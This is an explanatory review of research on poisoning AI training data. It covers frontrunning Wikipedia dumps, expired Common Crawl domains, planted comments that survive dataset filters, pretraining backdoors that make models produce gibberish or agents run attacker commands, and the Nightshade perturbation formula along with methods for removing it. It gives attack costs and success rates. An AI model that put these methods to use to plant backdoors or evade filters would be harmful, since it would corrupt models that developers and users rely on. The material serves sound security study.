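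The new system exports text from stored tables instead of reading through the articles one by one. The table of current page text is updated daily, according to Wikimedia Foundation's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025). Wikimedia Foundation's *Implement an Airflow job that runs and publishes the XML dumps* (2023) describes test runs in early 2024 in which developers gave the export program a single "publish until" date for a whole wiki. If the finished system also uses one cutoff, the formula for individual copy times does not apply to the new files. Exporting the full history of the English Wikipedia took about 26 hours in one run, according to Wikimedia Foundation's *Airflow jobs to do monthly XML dumps* (2025), but with a single cutoff that duration would not matter, because edits made during the export would not count.

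A single cutoff could make frontrunning simpler, since an attacker would have one time to predict instead of millions. But it would also force a large attack into a short period, when a burst of bad edits would be easier to notice. The move to monthly dumps gives an attacker fewer chances, but a poisoned dump remains the latest one for longer.

The old process also still exists. Wikimedia Foundation's *Wikimedia Downloads* labels the old XML dumps as deprecated and directs users to the new files. But in the January discussion on Wikimedia Phabricator, a developer wrote that there was no plan to remove "pages-articles", the old file containing the current text of articles. That file is a common starting point for text datasets, so some developers may still be training on articles copied the old way. The 6.5% estimate describes the 2022 dumps, and nobody seems to have repeated the timing measurement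 on either system since the change.

The new files come with SHA-256 hashes, according to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025). These hashes do not protect against frontrunning, because Wikimedia computes them after the false text is already in the file.

### Common Crawl

In an appendix to the first version of their paper, Carlini and colleagues considered Common Crawl, which publishes a new archive roughly every month. An attacker could buy an expired domain that earlier crawls had visited, and later archives would pick up whatever the attacker put there. Common Crawl has no editors to revert the change, so the attacker would only need to keep the domain, not predict when the crawler would visit. Links from that site could also lead the crawler to new pages. The researchers did not try this, but they spent 84 cents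 searching ten years of Common Crawl's index to see what finding suitable domains would cost.

The defences proposed for Wikipedia would do little here. A holding period achieves nothing if nobody reviews the pages, and a web page can change completely for innocent reasons. Carlini and colleagues suggest that developers might accept a picture and its caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, which would force an attacker to control more sites. They leave the details to future work.

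Common Crawl's size offers some protection. Its autumn 2022 archive contained 3.15 billion pages and about 380 tebibytes of data, so a megabyte of planted text would make up only 2.5 billionths of it. But developers usually train on a much smaller selection. In CC-100, a multilingual dataset drawn from Common Crawl, the same megabyte would make up 0.0012% of the English text and 9.1% of the text in Oromo, a language spoken mainly in Ethiopia. These percentages assume that the whole megabyte gets through CC-100's filters, which the researchers did not test.

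## Laboratory tests of whether planted content reaches and changes a model

Planted text has to get through a dataset's filters, and even then it might not change how a trained model behaves. Researchers can test both steps without changing live web pages. They add text to stored copies of web pages, run the copies through a developer's filters, and train their own models on data they have poisoned.

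### Comments on other people's pages

Graf and colleagues measured each factor in the probability that a comment planted in a comment section ends up in a training dataset. An attacker who posts comments doesn't need to buy an expired domain or know when snapshots are taken.

The researchers scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl's December 2025 archive and found comments on 3.4% of them. In stored copies of pages with comments, they replaced real comments with planted question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. They then applied the text extraction and filters used to build Dolma 3, the openly published training text of the Olmo language models.

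| Step | Share that gets through |
|---|---|
| The page has comments | 3.4% |
| The extraction software keeps the planted comment | 71.9% |
| The page passes rules on length, symbols and repetition | 28.8% |
| The page passes the English-language filter | 40.4% |
| The page passes the quality filter | 47.1% |

The three filters together let through about 5.5% of the pages that reach them, so the inclusion probability is:

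*P*(include) = 0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

An attacker who wants 250 planted comments in the final data must therefore try 250 / 0.0013, or about 190,000 pages. Most of those attempts would fail because the page has no comment section. The attacker would post only about 6,400 comments, a number that Graf and colleagues think automated tools could easily post.

The filters accept or reject whole pages and don't check for planted text, so whether a comment gets through depends mostly on the rest of the page. Pages with their original comments passed 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted comments.

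The 3.4% estimate probably overstates what an attacker could achieve. A page that displays comments may not accept new ones from strangers. In a larger count, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comment systems (23%) let people post without an account. The researchers did not post on live sites, so the estimate also does not account for spam filters and moderators. Because they sampled pages Common Crawl had already stored, they did not measure the chance that the crawler would return after an attacker had posted.

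Graf and colleagues point out that 0.13% of Common Crawl's pages is about twice Wikipedia's 0.067% share of the documents in Dolma 3. But an attacker would have to comment on every page with a comment section to reach that level, which means about 100 million comments in an archive of three billion pages.

The 5.5% figure also applies to only one set of filters and one kind of text. *Anti-AI in the Wild* tested the output of tools built by opponents of AI to interfere with crawlers. One of them, Poison Fountain, serves crawlers text and computer code with deliberate errors. Of its code samples, 66.5% contained invented facts, misused functions or broken logic, yet 93.6% passed the filters of StarCoder2, a public pipeline for code, compared with 95.0% of real source code. The filters check a document's format, not whether its content is correct, so false content that is well formatted is much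 more likely to pass than obvious junk.

### Advertisements and rewriting

Graf and colleagues found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages in Common Crawl. Almost 93% of the slots were empty placeholders. Advertising networks fill them only when a browser runs the page's scripts, and Common Crawl's crawler does not run scripts. Advertising might otherwise be an easier way to plant content, because anyone can buy space on thousands of sites at once without asking their owners.

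Some crawlers render pages as a browser does, so the researchers loaded 10,000 of the pages in a full browser. Most of the advertising slots then filled, but about three quarters of them held the advertisement in a separate frame that text extraction cannot read. Another 5.6% contained readable text, but all of it was Google's own topic suggestions or stray code. An advertiser's text can therefore be visible to every visitor and never reach the training data, and the same could be true of a decoy that a satellite can see.

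Planted text may also have to survive rewriting, because some developers use a language model to rephrase web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to rephrase four kinds of poisoned pages, 257 to 310 of each, that had already passed the filters. Claims that one company's product was better than another's survived on 65.3% of the pages. Strings of random characters, meant to teach a model to produce gibberish, survived on only 1.2%. In text meant to make a model obey harmful requests, the trigger survived on 6.7%.

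Rewriting removes most of the exact strings that many backdoors depend on but keeps ordinary claims. If a developer trained only on rewritten pages, an attacker would have to try commenting on more than 15 million pages, instead of 190,000, to get 250 gibberish comments into the data.

### Does the number matter, or the share?

The target of 250 comes from an experiment on how much poisoned data it takes to affect a language model. A model's size is usually given in parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, and the size of its training data in tokens, words or pieces of words. Training has two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text, mostly from the web. In post-training, developers use smaller, selected datasets to teach it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Planted web pages mainly reach the pretraining data.

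Pretraining is expensive, so researchers long studied poisoning only in post-training. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) were the first to test whether poisoned pretraining data still affected a model after post-training. They trained models of 600 million to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, and in most runs they poisoned 0.1% of the tokens. In a collection of a trillion tokens, that share is a billion tokens of planted text. If attackers needed a fixed share, they would have to plant more text in larger datasets, which would give developers some protection.

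Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested that assumption by planting a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, which gave eight combinations of model size and data. They tested each combination with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents and trained three models for each setup, for a total of 72.

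The researchers measured the effect by perplexity, which is low for text that a language model predicts well and high for gibberish. They counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 at every model size, but with 100 documents the attack failed. The amount of clean data made little difference, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much of it as the smallest.

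The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, which is 0.0035% of the training data for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for a 13-billion-parameter one. If the attack had required 0.1% of the largest model's training data, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

One likely reason is that larger models need fewer examples to learn, which offsets the dilution. Souly and colleagues also suggest that a model has to be trained on poisoned examples in a certain number of separate steps. When they put many poisoned examples into each step, the attack needed more examples in total.

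The pattern also held for other behaviours. The researchers took a half-pretrained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. As they varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, the attack's success depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true when they fine-tuned a finished model, Llama 3.1 8B, to obey harmful requests after a trigger, even when they increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), which studies small open models, reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can strengthen its effect.

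Of the three document counts Souly and colleagues tried for one simple behaviour, 250 was the lowest that worked, which does not establish a general threshold. Their documents also averaged 1,680 tokens, whereas a 37.5-word comment has about 50. The estimate of 190,000 pages therefore combines the survival rate of short comments with a threshold for documents more than 30 times as long, and neither study shows that 250 comments would be enough.

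### One picture among 400 million

Carlini and colleagues ran a similar test with the LAION-400M pictures they had chosen by caption from web domains that were for sale. They replaced 1,000 pictures per target, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and then trained a model of the same type as CLIP on the altered dataset.

In one version of the test, the goal was to make a CLIP-type model assign a chosen picture to the wrong class. Such a model turns the picture and several possible descriptions into lists of numbers, then chooses the description whose list is closest to the picture's. The attack succeeded 60% of the time. In the other version, the goal was to make the safety filter of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, classify a chosen picture as unsafe, and the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

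The researchers trained only one model and used ten classes for the first goal. If each class had one target picture, the 60% success rate is six out of ten, so the true rate could be quite different. Each success changed the model's answer for one particular picture, so the experiment does not show that 1,000 pictures could make a model misread a whole category, such as every photograph of a truck.

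Even so, the result suggests that the number of poisoned pictures matters more than their share. Carlini and Terzis had altered about 300 pictures in a dataset of three million. The same share of LAION-400M would be more than 40,000 pictures, but altering 1,000 was often enough.

### What later training removes

A backdoor planted in pretraining is useful to an attacker only if it survives the rest of the training. Souly and colleagues trained their German-switching models on clean data for at least 1,700 more steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The rate depended on how they had mixed in the poison, but they tested only three mixtures and could not identify a rule. In their main experiment, they spread the 250 documents at random through the pretraining data, so little clean training followed the last of them. They did not test whether the gibberish backdoor would survive realistic post-training.

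Zhang and colleagues had tested this a year earlier with four planted behaviours. In three of them, a trigger was meant to make the model produce gibberish, repeat the user's private instructions, or obey harmful requests. The fourth needed no trigger and was a general preference for one product or false fact over its alternative. After post-training, the models still showed every behaviour except obedience to harmful requests. The gibberish behaviour persisted even when only 0.001% of the tokens were poisoned.

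Graf and colleagues got a weaker result for preferences. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on data that included text favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. They then gave each model pairs of answers that differed only in which company they favoured, and measured how often the model gave a higher probability to the answer the attacker wanted. The table shows the percentage-point difference in that share between a model with 0.1% of its training tokens poisoned and an unpoisoned model of the same size.

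| Model size (parameters) | After pretraining | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| 65 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 150 million | +20.1 | +5.6 |
| 260 million | +19.6 | +4.9 |
| 709 million | +20.7 | +0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | +19.0 | +2.6 |

Instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses example requests and answers, removed most of the effect, especially in the larger models. In these tests, the researchers formatted the planted text as a conversation between a user and an assistant, which a filter could easily spot. When they removed the speaker labels to make it look more like an ordinary comment, the effect in the largest model disappeared.

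The two studies differ in several ways that could explain the disagreement. Zhang and colleagues planted 100 different preferences and false facts, whereas Graf and colleagues planted one preference per model and averaged the results for three pairs of companies. Each of the Graf models was also trained on only 40 short planted texts, repeated thousands of times at the highest poisoning rate, which may have taught it particular sentences more than a lasting opinion. The studies also used different post-training data. Both tested which of two prepared answers the model gave a higher probability, so neither measured how often a user would read the planted opinion.

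### Backdoors that make an agent act

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested whether poisoning could produce a more dangerous behaviour, in which an agent runs an attacker's program whenever a trigger appears. An agent is a model that carries out tasks by running commands on a computer. They pretrained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on poisoned web text, then put them through three stages of clean post-training.

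The backdoor survived with 0.1% of the data poisoned. When the trigger was a kind of text that could appear naturally in a user's request, the largest model produced the malicious command in about half of all attempts, and at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests. The latter figure was only 10.5% when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker would have to place in front of the agent. Unpoisoned models never produced the command.

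Post-training strengthened the backdoor. With the natural trigger, its success rate in the 4-billion-parameter model rose from 30.2% after pretraining to 92.0% after instruction tuning. Hu and colleagues explain that the model first had to learn the format in which agents receive requests and issue commands. It learned that format from the clean data, which did not correct what it had learned about the trigger.

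However, 0.1% of this dataset was about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times as many as in the gibberish experiment. With 250 documents, the success rate was zero in every run. These documents averaged about 200 tokens, much less than those of Souly and colleagues, so a run with 2,500 of them is a fairer comparison by volume. In that run the backdoor survived post-training, but the rare string triggered it for only 1.4% of requests, even when each request was tried 32 times.

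The same number of documents also had different effects on different models. With 50,000 documents and the rare string, the success rate was 0.6% for the small model, 20.8% for the medium model and 0.8% for the large model. These were single runs on datasets of different sizes, and chance strongly affects the results. Among three otherwise identical runs of the 4-billion-parameter model at the 0.1% rate, the rare string's success rate ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%.

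### Why the results differ

A trigger such as a rare string hardly ever appears in clean text, so almost nothing in the clean data contradicts what the model learns about it from the poisoned documents. But opinions about Boeing and Airbus are common on the web, so a planted preference has to compete with them, and then with post-training that teaches the model how to answer questions in general. This is probably the main reason a few hundred documents can plant a backdoor, while a general preference takes more text and fades more easily.

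A trigger does not guarantee that a planted behaviour will survive post-training, though. Zhang and colleagues used one when they tried to make models obey harmful requests, and post-training still removed the effect. Their post-training data included many examples of safe answers to harmful requests, which directly countered the planted behaviour. The complexity of the behaviour also seems to matter. A model only has to stop writing sensibly to produce gibberish, while the agent had to reproduce an exact command in the right situation.

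Implanting false beliefs also appears to take more documents. *Believe It or Not* (2025) describes attempts to implant invented facts by fine-tuning models on synthetic documents of about 500 tokens each. The models typically began to accept a false fact after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and less plausible facts needed more. The fine-tuning data presented only the attacker's version, so pretraining might require even more documents.

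An attacker who only wants to make a model worse overall faces a different relationship. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted varying shares of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the models became at predicting clean text. They define the damage Δ as the relative increase in perplexity and find that it approximately follows a power law:

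Δ ≈ *C* × ε^*a*

Here ε is the poisoned share of the data, and *C* and *a* are fitted to the results. If *a* were 2, as smooth mathematical models of training predict, halving the poisoned share would cut the damage to a quarter. The measured values of *a* were not whole numbers, and both *C* and *a* rose with model size. The formula implies that a fixed number of bad documents does less general damage to a given model as the clean data grows. The near-constant number that Souly and colleagues found therefore should not be applied to every kind of poisoning.

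### From test models to production models

The largest models in any published test of pretraining poisoning still seem to be those of Souly and colleagues, which had 13 billion parameters and were trained on 260 billion tokens. The 2026 experiments covered a wider range of behaviours and used more post-training, but on smaller models. In a training set of ten trillion tokens, the same 250 documents would be almost 40 times more diluted than in the largest test. The number of documents needed may stay the same at that scale, but nobody has shown that it does.

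The results on model size also conflict, so extrapolating from a single study could mislead. Hu and colleagues found that larger models were more likely to keep the backdoor through post-training, and they expect production models to be at least as vulnerable. Graf and colleagues found that larger models kept less of the planted preference. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) similarly points out that the 250-document result concerned gibberish and does not prove that so few documents could teach a leading model to steal data.

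Production training also includes steps that these tests left out. Many developers now add a stage between pretraining and post-training that gives high-quality data more weight, and Hu and colleagues write that the effect of this stage on poison is unknown. Large developers may use their own crawlers and filters, so the 0.13% that Graf and colleagues measured for Common Crawl and Dolma 3 may be too high or too low for them.

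None of the experiments followed a planted item from a live page to a trained model. Graf and colleagues came closest, but they simulated the comments in stored pages and, for the training tests, mixed planted text directly into the data. The other researchers also started with poison already in the training set. To succeed, an attacker's text must both reach the training data and change the model, and the text that does best at one may do badly at the other. For example, an attacker needs few documents to plant a backdoor with gibberish, but gibberish almost never survives rewriting.

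Zhang and colleagues suggest that a developer could deliberately include harmless backdoors in a full-scale pretraining run, at several poisoning rates, and check at the end which still work. This would show which backdoors survive real post-training at full scale without putting users at risk, but only the companies that train such models could do it.

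## Tests of the tools artists use to poison image generators

Artists who post their work online can first run it through free programs that add a perturbation meant to spoil it as training data. The two best known, Glaze and Nightshade, come from the same laboratory at the University of Chicago. By mid-2025 they had a combined total of more than 8.8 million downloads, according to the project page of LightShed, a program that defeats both. Most poisoning attacks are not publicly available, but anyone can obtain these two, so other researchers have been able to test them thoroughly. In the vocabulary of data poisoning, the artist is the attacker and the developer who trains on the picture is the defender, although most artists would say they are defending their work.

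### A style or a concept

Glaze is meant to stop style mimicry, in which someone gives a finished image generator, such as the openly published Stable Diffusion, a little more training on one artist's work. Shan, Cryan and colleagues (2023) write in *Glaze* that this fine-tuning can work with as few as 20 pictures and takes less than 20 minutes on a cheap graphics card. Glaze changes each picture so that a model detects a different style. A charcoal portrait still looks like charcoal to a person, but a model may treat it as an abstract painting in the style of Jackson Pollock. Someone who fine-tunes a generator on such portraits should get pictures that don't resemble the artist's work.

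Nightshade instead targets the base model that a company trains on hundreds of millions of pictures. It is meant to change what the model associates with a word, so that a user who asks for a cow gets something else. In a statement reported in Silicon Republic's *AI beware*, the developers said the aim is to "increase the cost of training on unlicensed data" until paying artists for licences becomes a sensible alternative.

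Nightshade is a better test than Glaze of whether outsiders can poison a web-scale dataset. A Nightshade picture has to get through a crawler and a developer's filters, and then affect a model trained on millions of other pictures. A glazed picture will almost certainly reach the model it is meant to affect, because someone mimicking an artist's style seeks out that artist's pictures and trains on little else. However, most published attempts to remove perturbations concern Glaze and similar tools.

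### Few pictures of any one thing

Older poisoning attacks on image models often needed poisoned samples approaching 20% of the training set, which is impractical when the set has hundreds of millions of pictures. Shan, Ding and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Nightshade* that an attacker corrupting a single concept competes only with the pictures of that concept. They counted nouns in the captions of LAION-Aesthetics, a dataset of about 600 million pictures. More than 92% of the nouns each appeared in the captions of fewer than 240,000 pictures, or 0.04% of the dataset. When they also counted captions with a related meaning, more than 92% of the concepts were still each linked to fewer than 0.2% of the pictures.

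The researchers call this concept sparsity. But unlike the trigger phrase in the 250-document experiments, "cow" appears in many clean captions, so the poisoned cow images have to outweigh the genuine ones.

The simplest way to poison an image generator is to mislabel pictures, for instance by posting photographs of handbags with captions about cows. This worked in the researchers' tests, but it took 500 to 1,000 samples per concept, and anyone who looks at the pictures can see that the captions are wrong. The samples also partly weaken each other's effect, because handbags vary in shape and photographs of them usually show other things too.

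### How Nightshade alters a picture

During most of an image generator's training, a component called a feature extractor compresses each picture into a list of numbers, called its features. The generator learns to produce these features, rather than pixels, from the caption. Nightshade exploits the difference between what a person sees in a picture and the features the extractor computes from it.

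The attacker starts with ordinary pictures of cows whose captions are plainly about cows. Next comes the choice of an unrelated target concept, such as handbags. Nightshade has an existing image generator produce typical pictures of the target, which serve as anchors. Generated pictures of handbags resemble each other more than photographs do, so all the poisoned samples pull the model in roughly the same direction. Finally, the program pairs each cow with an anchor and looks for the perturbation that solves

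minimise over *δ*:  *D*(*F*(*x* + *δ*), *F*(*x*ₐ)),  subject to |*δ*| < *p*

Here *x* is the picture of the cow, *x*ₐ is the anchor picture of a handbag, and *δ* is the perturbation, the amount added to or subtracted from each pixel. *F* is the feature extractor, and *D* is the distance between two lists of features. The program adjusts *δ* in many small steps to bring the altered cow's features as close as possible to the handbag's. The condition on the right keeps the change hard to see. In it, |*δ*| is the visible difference between the original and altered pictures, and *p* is the limit on that difference, which Shan and colleagues set to 0.07. They measured the difference with LPIPS, which uses a neural network to estimate how different two pictures look to people.

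The altered image still looks like a cow and is correctly captioned as one. But the generator trains on features close to those of a handbag, so it learns to produce those features when someone asks for a cow.

The artist does not know which feature extractor a future developer will use, so they have to compute the perturbation *δ* with a public one. In the tests, the attack was weaker when the developer's extractor differed from the artist's, but it usually still worked. The artist alters the picture file directly, and whether such a perturbation would survive being captured by someone else's camera is a separate question.

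### The training experiments

Shan and colleagues tested Nightshade on 91 everyday objects and 30 art styles. They trained one generator from scratch on a million captioned pictures and further trained three existing ones, including Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL), on 100,000 new pictures. They used a CLIP model and human raters to check whether the output still matched the prompt. On SDXL, fewer than 100 Nightshade samples were enough to control what the model produced for a concept, at most a fifth of the number needed when the pictures were simply mislabelled.

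That result comes from updating a finished model, which is easier to poison than the phrase "trained on billions of images" suggests. If a concept appears with 0.04% of pictures, an update of 100,000 pictures contains about 40 clean examples of it, so a hundred poisoned ones would outnumber them. In LAION-Aesthetics, the same concept would have 240,000 clean examples. The generator trained from scratch is a better guide to full training, and about 200 or fewer poisoned samples corrupted it too, but its dataset was 600 times smaller than LAION-Aesthetics. Developers do update their models with newly collected pictures, so the update experiment is realistic for that case, but it does not show that a hundred pictures would corrupt a concept in a base model trained on the full dataset at once.

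The damage also spread to related concepts. Poisoning "dog" affects "puppy" and "wolf" because the model represents these words with similar lists of numbers. The researchers grouped 2,000 concepts by how far their lists were from the poisoned concept's list, and measured how often the attack succeeded on each group.

| Distance from the poisoned concept | Average number of concepts | Success with 100 samples | Success with 300 samples |
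|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (the concept itself) | 1 | 85% | 97% |
| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 55% |
| More than 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 6% |

The spread of damage to related concepts helps artists who want to make unlicensed data expensive, since users can't avoid it by choosing a synonym. It also makes it harder for an attacker to stay hidden, because a developer who never checks pictures of wolves may well check pictures of dogs.

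When the researchers poisoned 250 concepts at once, with 100 samples each, SDXL lost much of its general ability to generate images, and its scores fell below those of a generator from 2017. *Understanding Implosion in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2024), from the same laboratory, offers a mathematical explanation. It models how a generator learns to match words to visual features, and proves that the matching gets harder as the number of poisoned concepts grows, until many ordinary prompts lead to meaningless features. But 250 concepts with 100 samples each require 25,000 poisoned pictures, a quarter as many as the 100,000 clean ones in an update, which is close to the 20% share that made the older attacks impractical.

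### Filters a developer might already use

The Nightshade team also tried four ways to keep the poisoned pictures out or make them harmless.

One defense was to discard the pictures on which a clean model makes unusually large errors. This worked poorly because clean pictures of rare subjects also produce large errors, and a developer needs those pictures to teach the model anything new. Another was to watch for a sudden increase in captions that mention a concept. The number of such captions varies a lot between collections as news and fashions change, so a hundred extra pictures seldom stand out.

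The researchers also filtered pictures by how well they matched their captions, much as LAION does with CLIP. At a setting that discarded about a tenth of the clean pictures, the filter caught roughly nine in ten mislabelled pictures but fewer than half of Nightshade's. Nightshade's captions describe what the pictures visibly show, so the picture of the cow often matches its caption closely enough to pass the filter.

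Finally, they replaced all the captions with new ones generated by a captioning model. The success rate fell by less than six percentage points, because the model usually recognised the cow and included the word "cow", which the attack requires.

Recaptioning has since become standard for large image generators, and the same laboratory showed that attackers can exploit it. In *On the Feasibility of Poisoning Text-to-Image AI Models via Adversarial Mislabeling*, Wu, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) perturbed pictures so that captioning models described them wrongly. The developer's own software then produces the mislabelled samples, so the attacker needs no control over the captions. The attack also worked on commercial captioning services from Google and Microsoft in more than 73% of attempts, even though the researchers had no access to the internals of either system. Defences helped, but an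 attacker who knew about them could get round them.

The poisoned pictures were in the training set from the start, as in most of the language-model tests, so the results do not show how many such pictures an artist would have to post.

### What the download figures can show

People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in the first five days after its release in January 2024, Shan and colleagues report in the final version of their paper. That number does not show that commercial models have already been corrupted, even though a hundred samples are enough to corrupt a concept.

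The download figures count copies of a program and do not show an effect on any commercial model. Nobody has published how many altered pictures those copies produced, how many of the pictures reached a public website, or how many a crawler then collected. Artists also draw many different things, so the altered pictures are spread over many concepts, and a hundred pictures of a hundred different subjects would probably do very little. Companies rarely disclose what they train on, and an outsider who sees a generator draw a bad cow cannot tell whether the cause was poisoning or an ordinary mistake. The same difficulty arises with campaigns to feed false text to crawlers.

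A developer could also have removed the pictures before training. Several groups have tested how hard that would be.

### Noise and an upscaler

Shan and colleagues reported that Glaze disrupted more than 92% of mimicry attempts under normal conditions and more than 85% when the mimic took countermeasures. Over a thousand artists took part in their surveys, and 93% of those who rated the results judged the protection successful. The first method to undo this protection, IMPRESS, appeared in 2023. In *A Response to Glaze Purification via IMPRESS*, Shan, Wu and colleagues (2023) tested the original IMPRESS code and found that it did little to undo the protection for artists who were not already famous.

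Hönig, Rando and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI*, then tried much simpler methods. They used Glaze or one of two similar tools, Mist and Anti-DreamBooth, to protect works by five historical and five contemporary artists. For each artist they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 18 protected pictures and generated new pictures from ten prompts. Five paid raters compared each result with one from a model fine-tuned on the unprotected originals.

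The success rate is the share of judgments in which a rater preferred the picture made from protected art. If the mimic had removed the protection completely, raters would choose at random and the rate would be 50%. If the protection worked perfectly, the rate would be close to zero.

The rate for Glaze was 30% even when the researchers did not try to remove the perturbation. They calculated that Glaze's original evaluation implied a rate of at most 10%. Artists cannot control which fine-tuning script a mimic uses, and the researchers attribute the difference to theirs, an ordinary script from a public website with slightly different settings from the Glaze team's.

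The most effective countermeasure was noisy upscaling. The mimic adds random noise to the protected picture, which overwhelms the perturbation, and then runs the picture through a public upscaling model that removes both. This brought the median rate to 40% or more for all three tools. It worked about as well for contemporary artists (43.5%) as for historical ones (42.2%), so the objection to IMPRESS did not apply. When the researchers counted only the best of four methods for each picture, the results for most artists were as good as those from unprotected art.

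The raters were not artists, because most of the artists Hönig and colleagues approached did not want to take part in a study that exposed weaknesses in their tools. An artist might notice differences that a paid rater misses, but the financial harm depends on what potential customers will accept, and they are not usually artists either.

Glaze's developers replied within days and conceded much of this. Their tests confirmed that noisy upscaling had a significant impact on the first version of Glaze and some impact on version 2.0. They objected that the method replaces many of the artist's pixels with pixels generated by the upscaler, so a mimic who removes more of the perturbation also loses more of the style. By their account, flat colours and smooth surfaces survive fairly well, while faces and heavily textured work suffer. They later added that the researchers' code produced better images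 than their own reimplementation had. They also released Glaze 2.1, changed to resist the attack.

Hönig and colleagues argue that an artist has to act first. Once a mimic has saved a protected picture, nobody can strengthen its protection, and the mimic can wait for a better removal method. The Glaze team defends its work by comparing it to virus scanners and spam filters, which are useful although each version eventually fails, and points out that artists can protect their pictures again with each update. That is a fair argument for giving artists a free tool, but it does not answer the point about timing, because an update does not strengthen the protection on copies that other people have already downloaded.

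Hönig and colleagues did not test Nightshade. A company applying noisy upscaling to a whole training set would have to process hundreds of millions of pictures instead of 18, and would blur the clean pictures as well as the poisoned ones. Knowing which pictures to treat would be more useful.

### LightShed

In *LightShed*, Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues (2025) built a detector that identified 99.98% of images poisoned with Nightshade and flagged no clean ones. It can also remove the perturbations it detects.

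The method works because anyone can run Nightshade. A defender runs any collection of clean pictures through the program, then subtracts each original from its poisoned version to get the exact perturbation. The defender can make as many labelled examples this way as necessary, and these are usually the hardest thing to obtain when building a detector. According to Glaze's description of the tool, its developers keep their code secret to make tailored attacks harder. But a defender who can produce the program's output doesn't need the code.

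Foerster and colleagues used such pairs to train a model that takes in a picture, suppresses its content and draws only the perturbation. If the picture is clean, there is nothing to draw and the output is nearly blank. If the picture is poisoned, a pattern appears. The software measures how much information the output contains, flags the picture if the amount exceeds a threshold, and subtracts the pattern to restore something close to the original. "It looks different from image to image, obviously, but it's still the same process," Hanna Foerster said in Fast Company Middle East's *Can artists really stop AI from stealing their work?*

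If the detection rate held on the live web, two in every 10,000 poisoned pictures would escape. To get a hundred past the detector, artists would have to place about 500,000 in the developer's collection, all targeting the same concept. The absence of false alarms matters nearly as much, because a detector that wrongly rejected one clean picture in a thousand would discard some 400,000 good pictures from LAION-400M. A test of limited size can't prove that the true false-alarm rate is zero, but it suggests that a developer could screen for Nightshade without losing much data.

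The Nightshade team had already argued in its 2023 paper that developers who detect poisoned pictures will leave them out of training, so the perturbation acts as a "do-not-train" mark that developers have a reason to respect. Many artists would be satisfied with that outcome, since they wanted companies to leave their work alone. But a developer with a tool like LightShed could clean the pictures and train on them anyway. And an attacker who wants to change the model gains nothing from pictures the developer discards.

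Foerster and colleagues release their code only on request and for research, so it is unknown whether any company screens its data this way. But a large developer could build its own detector from the same public programs.

### Would a less regular perturbation escape?

Foerster and colleagues report that their detector, LightShed, also works on perturbation methods other than Nightshade, including Glaze. *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models*, a later study by Martin, Chan and Ma (2025), suggests why. They made four versions of each of nine pictures, one clean, one treated with Glaze, one with Nightshade, and one with both. They then ran all 36 through LightShed and recorded its internal activity.

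The perturbations followed the shapes in the picture beneath them and concentrated along the same directions as its main lines and textures. This helps to hide them from people, but it also makes them regular, so a model can learn to reconstruct them. Nine pictures are too few to establish how often this holds, though the finding is consistent with LightShed's results on larger sets.

Using both tools on one picture made the perturbation easier to detect. But the download page for Nightshade (2024) advises artists whose style might be mimicked not to post a picture treated with Nightshade alone.

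Making the perturbation more random is an obvious response, but the LightShed researchers told Fast Company Middle East that this would risk spoiling the picture for human viewers. The limit *p* in Nightshade's formula allows only a small visible change, and using some of it for disguise leaves less for moving the picture towards the anchor. This trade-off does not rule out stronger designs. Foerster said the team had thought about some, though she could not promise that nobody would break those as well.

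### Newer attacks and old versions

Researchers have continued to publish removal methods. *GLEAN* (2024), published three months after Glaze 2.1, trained a model on that version's output to separate the perturbation from the picture, and reports promising results. *Off-The-Shelf Image-to-Image Models Are All You Need To Defeat Image Protection Schemes* (2026) used general image-editing models with no special training. In eight case studies covering six protection schemes, the models removed the perturbations when given the protected pictures and a simple instruction. A defender therefore needs no examples of the poison and doesn't have to know which tool produced it. Viswanath, one of the researchers, told UTSA that the artist gets one attempt at protecting a picture, while the adversary has "innumerable chances".

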